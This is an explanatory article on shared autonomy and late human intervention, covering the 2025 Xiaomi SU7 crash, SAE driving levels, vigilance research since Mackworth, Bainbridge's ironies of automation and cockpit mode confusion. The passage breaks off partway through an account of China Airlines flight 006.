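# Shared autonomy and human oversight that comes too late in vehicles, aircraft and medical devices

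## What shared autonomy is and when oversight comes too late

In shared autonomy, a machine does some or most of a task, and safety depends on both the machine and a person who can correct it. Examples include a driver using a steering assistant, an airline pilot using an autopilot, and a nurse in charge of an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The person is needed because the machine cannot handle every situation. Since the late 1940s, accident investigators and human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have examined what happens when that person has to step in and why the correction sometimes comes too late.

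A recent case is a crash in eastern China on the night of 29 March 2025. A Xiaomi SU7, an electric saloon, was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province while its highway assistant steered, accelerated and braked. Road works with barriers had diverted traffic into the opposite lane. Zhu's *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead* reprints the log of the drive that Xiaomi later published. At 22:44:24 the assistant gave the alert "Obstacle ahead" and began to slow the car. At 22:44:25 the driver took control, steering about 22 degrees to the left with the brake pedal at 31 per cent. Between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28 the car hit a concrete barrier at an estimated 97 km/h. All three people on board died.

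The driver responded to the alert in about a second and had two to four seconds in all, though both figures are rough because the log gives only whole seconds. In that time the car slowed by 19 km/h, which left it with about 70 per cent of its kinetic energy. The log is Xiaomi's own preliminary account, and the car's owner, whose fiancée was among the dead, said he was sceptical of the company's statement. The log also records a mild distraction alert one minute after the assistant came on and a reminder to hold the steering wheel nearly eight minutes before the crash. According to *Xiaomi shares fall after reports of deadly SU7 car crash* (Lew, 2025), the driver apparently did not have hands on the wheel at the time of that reminder.

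### Sharing, trading and supervising

In shared control, a person and a machine act on the same task at the same time. With lane-keeping assistance, for example, a motor nudges the steering wheel while the driver's hands stay on it, and both forces determine the car's path. In traded control, the person and the machine take turns having full control. A driver who switches on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front, hands over control of the pedals and takes it back by braking.

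Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank introduced the terms "shared control" and "traded control" in 1978 in work on undersea robots. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, apply them to cars and point out that a driver can share and trade control at the same time. With a steering assistant and adaptive cruise control both on, the driver shares control of the steering and trades control of the speed.

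In supervisory control, the machine acts continuously while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes when needed. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, picks the rooms, checks on it occasionally and lifts it off the rug when it gets stuck. The idea dates from a 1967 article by William Ferrell and Sheridan on the control of a remote robot. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) recounts that such a robot needs only to reach some goals independently, while the supervisor sets the intermediate ones. *Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) lists jobs of this type in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban rail and the monitoring of hospital patients.

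Supervision and traded control overlap, because a driver who has handed over the controls supervises the car until taking them back. The SU7 driver traded control of the pedals and steering with the car, and was its supervisor during the minutes when it drove. Abbink and colleagues use "shared control" more narrowly, for tasks that the person or the machine could each perform alone under ideal circumstances, and in which both act in the same cycle of perceiving and responding. A collision warning falls outside that definition because it leaves the whole response to the driver. A computer that stabilises a fighter aircraft also falls outside it if no pilot could fly the aircraft unaided.

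Many writers use "shared control" more loosely. De Winter and colleagues complain that even human factors experts apply it to any imperfect automation in which a person has a vital role. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of how ready drivers are to take over, still uses the phrase for cars that drive themselves until they ask for help, which is trading under Sheridan and Verplank's definition. Using one term for both sharing and trading hides a practical difference. A driver who gave up the wheel ten minutes ago may have to work out what is going on before doing anything useful, while one who is already steering has no control to regain.

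"Shared autonomy" has no settled meaning. *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)* (2022) notes that existing definitions are rough and differ in focus, some emphasising the technology and others the interaction between human and robot. The term is most useful when it covers shared control, traded control and supervision, wherever safety depends on both the human and the machine.

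### The SAE driving levels

For cars, the usual vocabulary comes from SAE, an engineering standards body. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, sorts driving features into six levels according to the roles of the user and the system. It sets no safety requirements for those features.

| Level | What the feature does | Who watches the road | Who responds at the feature's limits |
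|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as automatic emergency braking | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Supports steering or speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | Supports steering and speed together | Driver, throughout | Driver, at once |
| 3, conditional automation | Drives under limited conditions | Car, until it asks the driver to take over | Driver, after a request |
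| 4 | Drives under limited conditions | Car | Car |
| 5 | Drives under all conditions | Car | Car |

The SU7's assistant was a Level 2 feature. SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) says that a person using a feature at that level is still driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". The feature may miss an object altogether, and spotting it remains the driver's job.

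At Level 3 the driver may look away, but when the feature requests, "you must drive" (SAE, 2022). A Level 3 car therefore has to give an inattentive driver time to get ready, as CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains, while a Level 2 car may hand back control without notice. A Level 4 car never relies on a driver to take over. If it cannot go on, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop.

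The driver's physical effort falls roughly steadily as the level of automation rises, but the job as a whole does not get steadily easier. A Level 2 driver has little to do with their hands and feet but must still watch the road as closely as someone driving manually. A Level 3 driver may be reading when the request to take over comes.

### The timing condition

Whether a person can rescue the situation depends on a sum. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act, and then the action has to take effect. All of this must fit into the time budget, the time from a request or failure until harm occurs if nobody acts:

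*notice + understand + decide + act + take effect < time budget*

Most driving experiments report takeover time, which usually ends when the driver first acts on the controls. A short takeover time therefore doesn't guarantee a good outcome, as in the SU7 crash, where the driver's takeover time was about a second.

Someone who has not been following events is likely to spend much of the total time noticing and understanding what is happening. Such a person lacks situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined in 1995, in what became the standard form, as perceiving what is present, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. De Winter and colleagues illustrate it with a parked sports car. An alert driver sees that the car's front wheel is turned, realises that it might pull out, and gets ready to brake.

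A person supervising automation must also keep track of the machine. In her talk *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (2018), Endsley said a supervisor needs to know whether the machine is working, whether it is getting good data, whether it is still within the range its designers programmed, and whether its actions will meet the person's goals. People who have dropped out of the loop, meaning they no longer follow the process closely enough to take control immediately, are slow to detect a problem and then slow to regain their understanding. Endsley also argued that more reliable automation makes this worse, because the supervisor has less reason to monitor it.

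The sum is easiest to see with numbers. A car travels at 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres per second, towards a stationary obstacle that becomes visible at 150 metres. If nobody acts, it hits the obstacle after 4.5 seconds. Hard braking at 7 m/s² needs about 79 metres to stop the car:

*33.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 79 m*

That leaves about 71 metres, which the car covers in 2.1 seconds. In that time the driver must notice the obstacle, realise that the car will not stop for it, decide to brake and press the pedal hard.

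(A reader who adds up clock times will find a mismatch, because the stop itself lasts 4.8 seconds, longer than the whole budget. Braking slows the car and so postpones the impact. The "take effect" term has to be the share of the budget that braking uses up, which is 79 metres at the original speed, or 2.4 seconds.)

If the driver starts to brake after 3 seconds instead of 2.1, the car still hits the obstacle at about 73 km/h. Higher speeds leave the driver less time to react because the car reaches the obstacle sooner and needs more road to stop. At 100 km/h the driver would have 3.4 seconds before having to brake, and at 130 km/h only 1.6. On a surface slippery enough to halve the deceleration, the car would need 159 metres to stop from its original speed, so it would hit an obstacle 150 metres away even if the driver braked immediately.

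The example counts time from the moment the obstacle becomes visible. A driver who relies on the car's alert has less time. If the alert comes one second after the obstacle is in view, 1.1 seconds remain. The example also leaves out steering, which may let a driver avoid an obstacle when it is too late to stop.

Designers of Level 3 cars can also calculate how early a takeover request must come. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, proposes a time budget equal to the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. A single budget would not suit everyone, since the review found that takeover time varies considerably between drivers and driving contexts (the section on takeover time covers later experiments and their definitions). Outcomes improved once the budget exceeded the predicted takeover time but worsened when it became unnecessarily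 long, though the review describes this pattern only qualitatively.

Remote oversight lengthens several terms of the sum. A person in a control room notices a problem later because the camera image takes time to arrive and much of what a driver or ship's officer would feel does not reach the control room. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) notes that ship operators on shore may miss sensory aspects of the vessel, and that their situation awareness suffers. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of twelve articles on oversight, reports from the maritime work among them that a remote overseer has more difficulty forming an accurate picture and choosing the safest action. The command then has to travel back, so communication delay enters the sum twice. At 120 km/h, a vehicle travels 3.3 metres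 in each tenth of a second. If the image takes 0.2 seconds to arrive and the command 0.2 seconds to return, the 2.1 seconds in the example shrink to 1.7, before any allowance for the poorer view.

### The grey zone

A grey zone is a situation that the machine cannot handle and that the person formally responsible lacks the information, time or means to correct.

Research on human oversight in general reaches much the same requirements by asking what makes oversight effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) judges oversight by whether it reduces risk. It argues that the overseer therefore needs causal power, meaning some way to affect the system or its consequences, and enough knowledge of the risk to know an action that would reduce it. Both must come in time. A driver cannot brake soon enough to prevent a collision half a second away,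 and knowledge that arrives after the impact comes too late to prevent it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that highly autonomous systems typically run faster than people can react, which makes real-time monitoring impossible. It suggests slowing the system down or narrowing its scope until a supervisor can keep up.

Saghafian and colleagues observe that the operator ends up responsible for the consequences even though automation has reduced the operator's involvement and understanding. A grey zone differs from bad luck because someone is formally responsible for preventing the harm, even though their ability to act has shrunk.

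If any one ingredient is missing, the problem is a different one. For example, if the machine can handle the situation, the outcome no longer depends on the person's attention, and the problem becomes one of engineering and testing. China's regulators have moved in this direction since the SU7 crash. Wu (2025) reported in *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks* that draft rules for Level 2 cars, published in September 2025, include a test with highway construction similar to the Anhui site.

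If no person is responsible for stepping in, as at Level 4, a failure may be just as deadly, but the manufacturer cannot assume that a driver will catch it and has to design the car to stop safely on its own. If a person is responsible and has the information, time and means to step in, the case is an ordinary handover. Abbink and colleagues consider traded control a reasonable choice under exactly those conditions, because the operator can then safely attend to something else.

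Oversight can fail even when there is enough time to act. In 2018 a test car with an automated driving system killed a pedestrian, the first such death on record. According to the *Proceedings*, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, longer than the total time available in the worked example, but did not predict her path correctly or slow down. Nothing in those seconds alerted the operator, who could have braked but was looking at her phone.

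It is unclear how well the SU7 crash fits the definition. The driving assistant was very probably in a situation it could not handle. Xiaomi recalled 116,887 cars of the standard version in September 2025, and Wu reported that the regulator's notice cited defects in how the assistant recognised, warned of and handled certain extreme scenarios. Insurance Journal's *China’s EV Automaker Xiaomi to Fix Assisted Driving Issue* (2025) describes Level 2 as requiring constant attention, so the driver was formally responsible. It is less certain whether the driver had enough time to react. There was far too little time after the alert, and by that measure the arrangement failed the driver. But a watchful driver may have had plenty of time after the barriers became visible, and by that measure the driver failed to watch. The published log does not show when the barriers could first have been seen.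 Which measure is fairer depends on whether people can keep watching a machine that nearly always works correctly.

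## From vigilance tests to the ironies of automation, 1948 to 1983

The first systematic experiments on how long people can keep watching for something rare grew out of wartime patrols in which British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on alertness written with tank crews in mind, recounts that the observers missed more and more of the submarines' radar blips as a flight went on, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his results in 1948.

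### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a plain white surface on which a six-inch pointer moved round in equal steps, one per second. Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, and the person watching had to report it. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, there were 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one in every hundred movements. Some people watched for an hour, others for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them.

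Detection fell after about half an hour and stayed low. Shalev calls the drop drastic, while *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts it at about 10 per cent after 30 minutes, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement and have since found it with many other tasks, often earlier in the watch. In 1974, Teichner put at least half of the eventual loss within the first 15 minutes.

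Mackworth also tried to prevent the loss. A rest after the first half hour fully restored performance. Another group had to listen for a telephone while watching, which made them worse overall. They received one call, an hour in, and their detection rose sharply after the caller urged them to try harder. A further group also watched a display of an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them to expect more skips then, but the warning made no difference. The results of the rest and the telephone call suggest that people late in a watch could still see the skips.

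### Why detection falls

A missed signal can mean that the observer could not tell it from the background, or that the observer had some inkling of it and did not report it. Signal detection theory separates these using the hit rate *H*, the share of real signals that the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of ordinary events that the observer wrongly reports as signals. Sensitivity is

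*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose an observer starts by reporting 80 per cent of the skips and 5 per cent of the ordinary movements. Sensitivity is then about 2.5. An hour later the observer reports 70 per cent of the skips and 2.5 per cent of the ordinary movements, and sensitivity is still about 2.5. The observer can tell skips from ordinary steps as well as before but wants more evidence before speaking up.

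*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that many experiments have found this pattern. It may arise because people learn how rare the signals are and adjust. Real losses of sensitivity seem to occur only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or rapid events. The adjustment is reasonable for anyone supervising a reliable machine, because nothing is wrong nearly all the time, but it also makes the supervisor slow to believe the first signs of a real failure.

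Two families of theory try to explain the vigilance decrement. Overload theories hold that watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. Underload theories hold that watching demands so little that people respond automatically and their minds wander. A brain-stimulation study, *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, describes how to test them against each other. Adding demands should make the decrement worse if overload theories are right, while removing demands should make it worse if underload theories are right.

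Experiments have supported both the overload and the underload explanations. When Jerison asked people to monitor three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and his colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch for several hours and found little or no decline, although the watchers missed signals throughout. Practice may explain part of the difference. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until detection became automatic, and performance held steady for the whole session. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, still report no consensus. The disagreement matters for design because the cause determines whether a supervisor needs less to do or more.

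### Dividing the work

While Mackworth's successors studied how well people keep watch, engineers were deciding which jobs to give to machines. In 1951 a report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, compared the abilities of people and machines. It rated people better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts learned long before, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. It rated machines better at responding quickly and precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly, calculating, and doing many things at once.

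Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe the method that went with the list, which was to break a system down into functions and then ask whether a person or a machine should perform each one. Its nickname is MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

When a machine takes over a function, someone has to check that the machine performs it properly. This checking is a new function that was not in the original breakdown, so nobody compares people and machines on it, and it falls to the person by default. According to Mackworth's results, people do this job badly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge also objected that the list does not cover how person and computer will work together, or how to keep up the person's skill and motivation once the machine has taken its share of the work.

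Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on undersea robots set out ten levels of automation for a decision, rather than only a choice between person and machine. These levels are separate from the SAE driving levels.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps to work out the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow |
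| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked |
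| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all and, if it does it, whether to tell the person |

The biggest change for oversight comes between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, nothing happens if the person is distracted. At level 6, the action goes ahead unless the person objects, so safety depends on whether the "plenty of time" is long enough to notice, understand and decide. From level 7 upwards, the person hears about the action afterwards, if at all. The scale suits decisions that come one at a time better than it suits a steering assistant, which makes small corrections continuously and gives the driver no separate moment to approve each one.

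Sheridan also divided the supervisor's job into five functions: planning what the machine should do, teaching it by programming, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. A nurse with an infusion pump works out the dose and rate, enters them, checks on the pump, stops it if something is wrong, and draws on the experience next time. Most of the planning and teaching happens before the machine starts, often without time pressure. Monitoring is close to Mackworth's task, and the supervisor may have to intervene within seconds.

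### Controlling compared with watching

Wickens and Kessel tested whether people notice failures better when they control a system by hand than when they monitor an automated one. Strauch (2017), a reassessment also titled *Ironies of Automation*, reports that they do. This is probably because people steering by hand know how the system should respond to each movement of the controls and can feel when that response changes. People who only watch see the combined behaviour of the system and the automation, which may be correcting for the fault.

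According to Bainbridge's summary of a 1981 chapter by Ephrath and Young on how pilots detect control failures, manual control gave better overall performance when there was a single control loop, meaning one quantity to keep on target. In a cockpit simulator, with much more going on, performance was better with the autopilot. Manual control gives people information but takes up attention. They have enough attention to manage one loop, but in a busy cockpit they need it for other tasks. Bainbridge's summary covers how well the system was controlled, not how many failures people caught, but the same trade-off probably affects both.

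Automation does not always free that attention. In another study, presented by Ephrath in 1980, computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when the difficulty was in the environment, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with it, and more deeply when something was wrong with the aircraft. Keeping a person in manual control is therefore not a general cure for poor monitoring.

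### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge brought these findings together in a five-page paper. She wrote mainly about process industries, such as chemical production, where operators run a plant from a control room. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much of the work as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator must watch the automatic system and either take over when it fails or call someone who can.

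Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, and it settles quickly. A beginner overshoots and overcorrects, so the process swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may have become a beginner again. Such an operator also cannot easily tell whether a bad reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction. Because the automation has just failed, the situation is probably unusual and calls for more skill than normal.

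Diagnosing the fault requires knowledge, which people retain by using it. They forget what they learn in a classroom unless they practice it. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

The operator also needs to understand what the process is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this understanding. An operator who has to take over at once doesn't have that time and can act only on minimal information.

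Bainbridge cited Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens, and concluded that watching for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible". Mackworth's results do not support so strong a claim, because performance fell by only about 10 per cent and recovered after a rest. But his pointer skipped every 100 seconds on average, whereas a plant may run for months between serious faults, and people detect signals less reliably as they become rarer. The half-hour limit is therefore doubtful, but Bainbridge was right that people are poor at watching for rare faults. She added that operators stop monitoring equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time, which later experimenters measured as complacency. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking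 them in.

Even a perfectly attentive operator would have trouble judging the computer's decisions. Companies install the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge asked on what basis the operator should overrule the computer if the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough.

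She also considered the operator's experience of the job, which is boring and carries heavy responsibility but gives no chance to acquire the skills that responsibility requires. She knew of one plant where operators on the night shift would turn off the automatic control and run the process by hand unless a manager was there.

### Her remedies

Bainbridge's first remedy was to match the response to the speed of the failure. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the process must keep running but can be left for several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. For failures of intermediate speed, operators can gain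 time with responses they have practised until they need little thought.

In the Xiaomi crash, only a few seconds passed between the alert and the impact. Bainbridge's rule would therefore require an automatic response, unless a driver watching the road would have seen the barriers well before the alert.

To help people notice failures, Bainbridge recommended audible alarms and, if necessary, alarms for failures of other alarms. She warned that a mass of flashing red lights would only confuse people. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A controller that corrects for a growing fault hides it until the correction reaches its limit, so the system should report unusual changes in what it controls. If operators must check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that they can follow, even if that is less efficient. She rejected adding artificial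 computer failures to keep people alert, because operators would then stop trusting the system.

To preserve skill, operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

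Her final suggestion was to let the computer support a person who stays involved, for example by giving advice, catching errors or taking over some tasks when the workload is high. The person must then know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Otherwise the same trouble will arise as in a human team in which nobody is sure who is responsible for what.

### How the argument has held up

Bainbridge named no accidents. Strauch looked for later accidents that matched her predictions. He had worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board and taken part in several of the investigations he discusses.

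The closest match is the cruise ship *Crown Princess* in 2006. Its captain and his deputy switched on an automatic navigation system with the wrong setting for the sea state, and the ship began to wander. They raised the steering limit to silence the resulting alarms, and this made the wandering worse. About 17 minutes after switching the system on, they handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. When the turns grew larger, the second mate switched to manual steering and set off a series of increasingly large swings, until the ship leaned 24 degrees. The accident injured 298 of the 4,454 people on board.

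The swings match Bainbridge's description, but Strauch's account gives no evidence that the second mate's steering had deteriorated through disuse. He clearly lacked information, since he did not know what the settings were and the officers who chose them had not understood them. The case therefore supports her point about the operator's picture of the process better than her point about fading skill.

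When an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, alarms sounded almost immediately in the control room in Canada. For more than 17 hours the operators thought the alarms indicated a harmless break in the flow of oil, which they tried to close by pumping harder. They pumped for almost an hour and a half in total, pushing more oil out through the rupture. They also called in supervisors, who accepted the wrong diagnosis. Bainbridge had warned that this could happen when supervisors do not keep their own knowledge in use. The pipeline spilled over 800,000 gallons, and the cleanup cost more than $1 billion. The operators had enough time to act, unlike a driver with only a few seconds, but the alarms did not prevent the spill from growing because the operators misunderstood them.

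Strauch also describes a problem that Bainbridge had not foreseen, which is that automation can hide skills that were already poor as well as erode good ones. The captain of a turboprop that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had failed two flight examinations, at least partly because of his instrument approaches, before passing on later attempts. He normally let the autopilot fly these approaches, which hid the weakness. On the accident flight, the autopilot kept the aircraft on the correct path, but he failed to notice that the airspeed, which he had to control himself, was falling too low.

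These accidents show that her predictions can come true, but Strauch chose them because they fit, and a list of accidents leaves out the times an operator stepped in successfully. Strauch also reports that the United States had two or three major air transport accidents a year around 1983. By 2017, its most recent fatal airline accidents were in 2013 and 2009, even though cockpits had become far more automated. He credits better procedures, oversight, training and equipment, including systems that warn pilots of high ground ahead. Automation can therefore make a system much safer overall while leaving people badly prepared for the failures that remain.

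Airlines and regulators have adopted Bainbridge's remedies only in part. The airline whose Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013 required pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying. Strauch expects the ironies to persist in any case, because no developer can guarantee a system free of unforeseen faults, and so regulators and the public will still want a person in charge.

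Hollnagel and Dekker extend the criticism to the human factors profession. They argue that it treats people as unreliable components and uses training, procedures, design and automation to make their actions vary less. Yet actual work always differs from what designers imagined, and people make up the difference by varying their actions. They also identify an assumption that Bainbridge had left implicit, the substitution principle, which states that a machine can replace a person in one function without changing anything else. This is true only if the parts of a system do not affect one another.

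Hollnagel and Dekker illustrate their argument with examples but report no measurements of their own. Their target is wider than Bainbridge's, but the two papers overlap more than that suggests. Bainbridge had already written that procedures cannot cover every possibility, and that it is ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Hollnagel and Dekker go further in their practical advice, which is to ask operators what gets in their way before designing the system, rather than design it around an imagined worker.

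## Automation surprise in cockpits and on ships, 1985 to 1999

Airline cockpits soon produced the best-documented examples of the problems Bainbridge described. In the 1980s airlines began to fly "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replaced many of the dials and a flight management computer could follow a route from soon after take-off to landing. These aircraft sometimes did things that experienced pilots had not expected and could not immediately explain. Researchers call this an automation surprise.

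### How modes multiplied

A mode is a setting that determines what a machine does with a given input. Early autopilots had few modes. On the Boeing 737-300, pilots could type a route with altitudes and speeds into a keyboard unit and let the computer follow it, or they could set a single target, such as a heading, on a separate panel and choose a mode to reach it. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, count at least five ways of changing altitude. To use them all safely, a pilot had to know how each mode flew the aircraft, which targets it used and how to switch smoothly to another.

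The modes could also change without a command. When the aircraft reached a target altitude, the computer switched from climbing to holding that altitude. It also changed modes to prevent dangerous flight. If a pilot requested a climb so steep that the airspeed fell out of the permitted range, the computer abandoned the requested climb rate and switched to a mode that protected the airspeed. The climb rate could then change dramatically although nobody had touched the controls. A few letters on the flight instruments showed the new mode.

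Psychologists had already studied mode errors in word processors, where a user types a command that would be right in a different mode. A word processor does nothing until the user presses a key, but an aircraft can change modes by itself, so a pilot can make a mode error by doing nothing. Mode confusion, in which the operator believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another, therefore became a problem of monitoring as well as of pressing the right button.

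### What pilots reported

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) followed Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines for three years. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload and errors. About 55 per cent of those with more than a year on the 757 agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20 per cent agreed that they did not understand some of its modes and features.

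Wiener said the three most common questions pilots asked in glass cockpits were "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" These correspond closely to the three parts of Endsley's situation awareness, applied to the computer instead of the outside world. A pilot can know exactly where the aircraft is and still be unable to answer any of them.

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire about these surprises to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Data entry accounted for 54 reports, largely because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software. Another 38 concerned how the computer calculated and followed a vertical path, and 28 concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded.

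One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. The crew did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. By the time the pilots had worked out why and started the descent, the aircraft was well above its planned path. To get back to the path, the aircraft descended under computer control at 6,000 feet per minute, which set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum permitted speed.

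Only 15 per cent of the pilots replied, and those with a surprise to describe may have been more likely to do so. The counts show what kinds of surprise occur but are a poor guide to how often. Pilots' attitudes to automation, however, seem to have been stable. In *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward repeated part of Wiener's questionnaire at another US airline in 1998 and received 562 usable replies from 2,909 pilots. The answers were only slightly more favourable than those of a decade earlier, although the typical respondent had more than twice as many hours on the aircraft.

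### What pilots knew when it mattered

Pilots cannot report gaps in their knowledge that they are unaware of, so Sarter and Woods also had 20 airline pilots fly a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. The researchers included tasks that would expose misunderstandings and asked questions during quiet parts of the flight.

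Most pilots managed routine tasks, such as changing the route, without trouble. They did much worse when asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots. At that speed the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, pushes the throttles forward again if the pilot only pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step. One of the four who included it thought it was standard procedure and did not know the reason for it.

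Pilots also had trouble leaving the automatic approach mode, which they might have to do to avoid another aircraft. Only three could name all three ways to leave it, and seven could name none. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

These results are better evidence of gaps in the pilots' knowledge than of the consequences of those gaps. The pilots only described what they would do in an abandoned take-off, and two said they would hold the throttles back by hand, which might have worked. But the researchers also simulated the loss of the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the instrument from which the guidance symbols had disappeared.

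### Mode confusion as two diagrams

A state diagram sets out the states a machine can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Mode confusion becomes easier to analyse with two such diagrams, one for the machine and one for what the operator believes about it. Let *m* be the machine's actual mode and *p* the mode in the pilot's mind. Each event *e* updates both:

*m → M(m, e)* and *p → P(p, e)*

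*M* stands for the machine's rules and *P* for the pilot's version of them. Confusion is possible if some sequence of events leads to a pair (*m*, *p*) in which *m* and *p* differ in a way that matters for flying the aircraft.

A crash at Bangalore in 1990 supplies a small example. The aircraft was an Airbus A320. In simplified form, three of its rules were:

1. While descending, if the pilot dials in a lower altitude, keep descending in the same mode.
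2. On coming within 200 feet of the altitude set, switch to "altitude acquisition" and begin to level off.
3. In altitude acquisition, if the pilot dials in a lower altitude, switch to "open descent", in which the engines idle and the aircraft controls its speed by raising or lowering its nose.

Now suppose the pilot's diagram contains only the first rule.

| Event | Machine's mode | Mode in the pilot's mind |
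|---|---|---|
| Start | Descent, engines control speed | Descent, engines control speed |
| Aircraft comes within 200 feet of the altitude set | Altitude acquisition, engines control speed | Descent, engines control speed |
| Pilot dials in a lower altitude | Open descent, engines idle | Descent, engines control speed |

The diagrams diverge in the second step, but nothing looks wrong because the engines still control the speed. In the third step, the pilot does something that has always been safe, and the engines go to idle. Sarter and Woods believe the Bangalore pilot made this mistake. With no engine power, the aircraft had to descend steeply to keep up its speed. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to help.

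A pilot's diagram can safely be simpler than the machine's if it merges only modes that respond the same way to everything the pilot might do. Here it merges descent with altitude acquisition, which respond differently to the altitude dial. Designers can fix the mismatch by removing the third rule, or by training pilots to expect altitude acquisition and displaying it prominently.

A real autopilot has too many combinations to check by hand. In 1999 the computer scientist John Rushby showed how to search them with a model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of events. The search can prove that a confusion is possible but not estimate how likely it is, and it requires a realistic guess at what pilots believe about how the autopilot works.

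### China Airlines 006 and silent compensation

On 19 February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific, bound for Los Angeles, when its outer right engine lost power. The left engines were now pushing harder than the right ones, which tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right. The autopilot kept the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left. Pilots normally correct uneven thrust with the rudder, but the autopilot could not use it and the captain did not. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot had to turn the wheel further and further.

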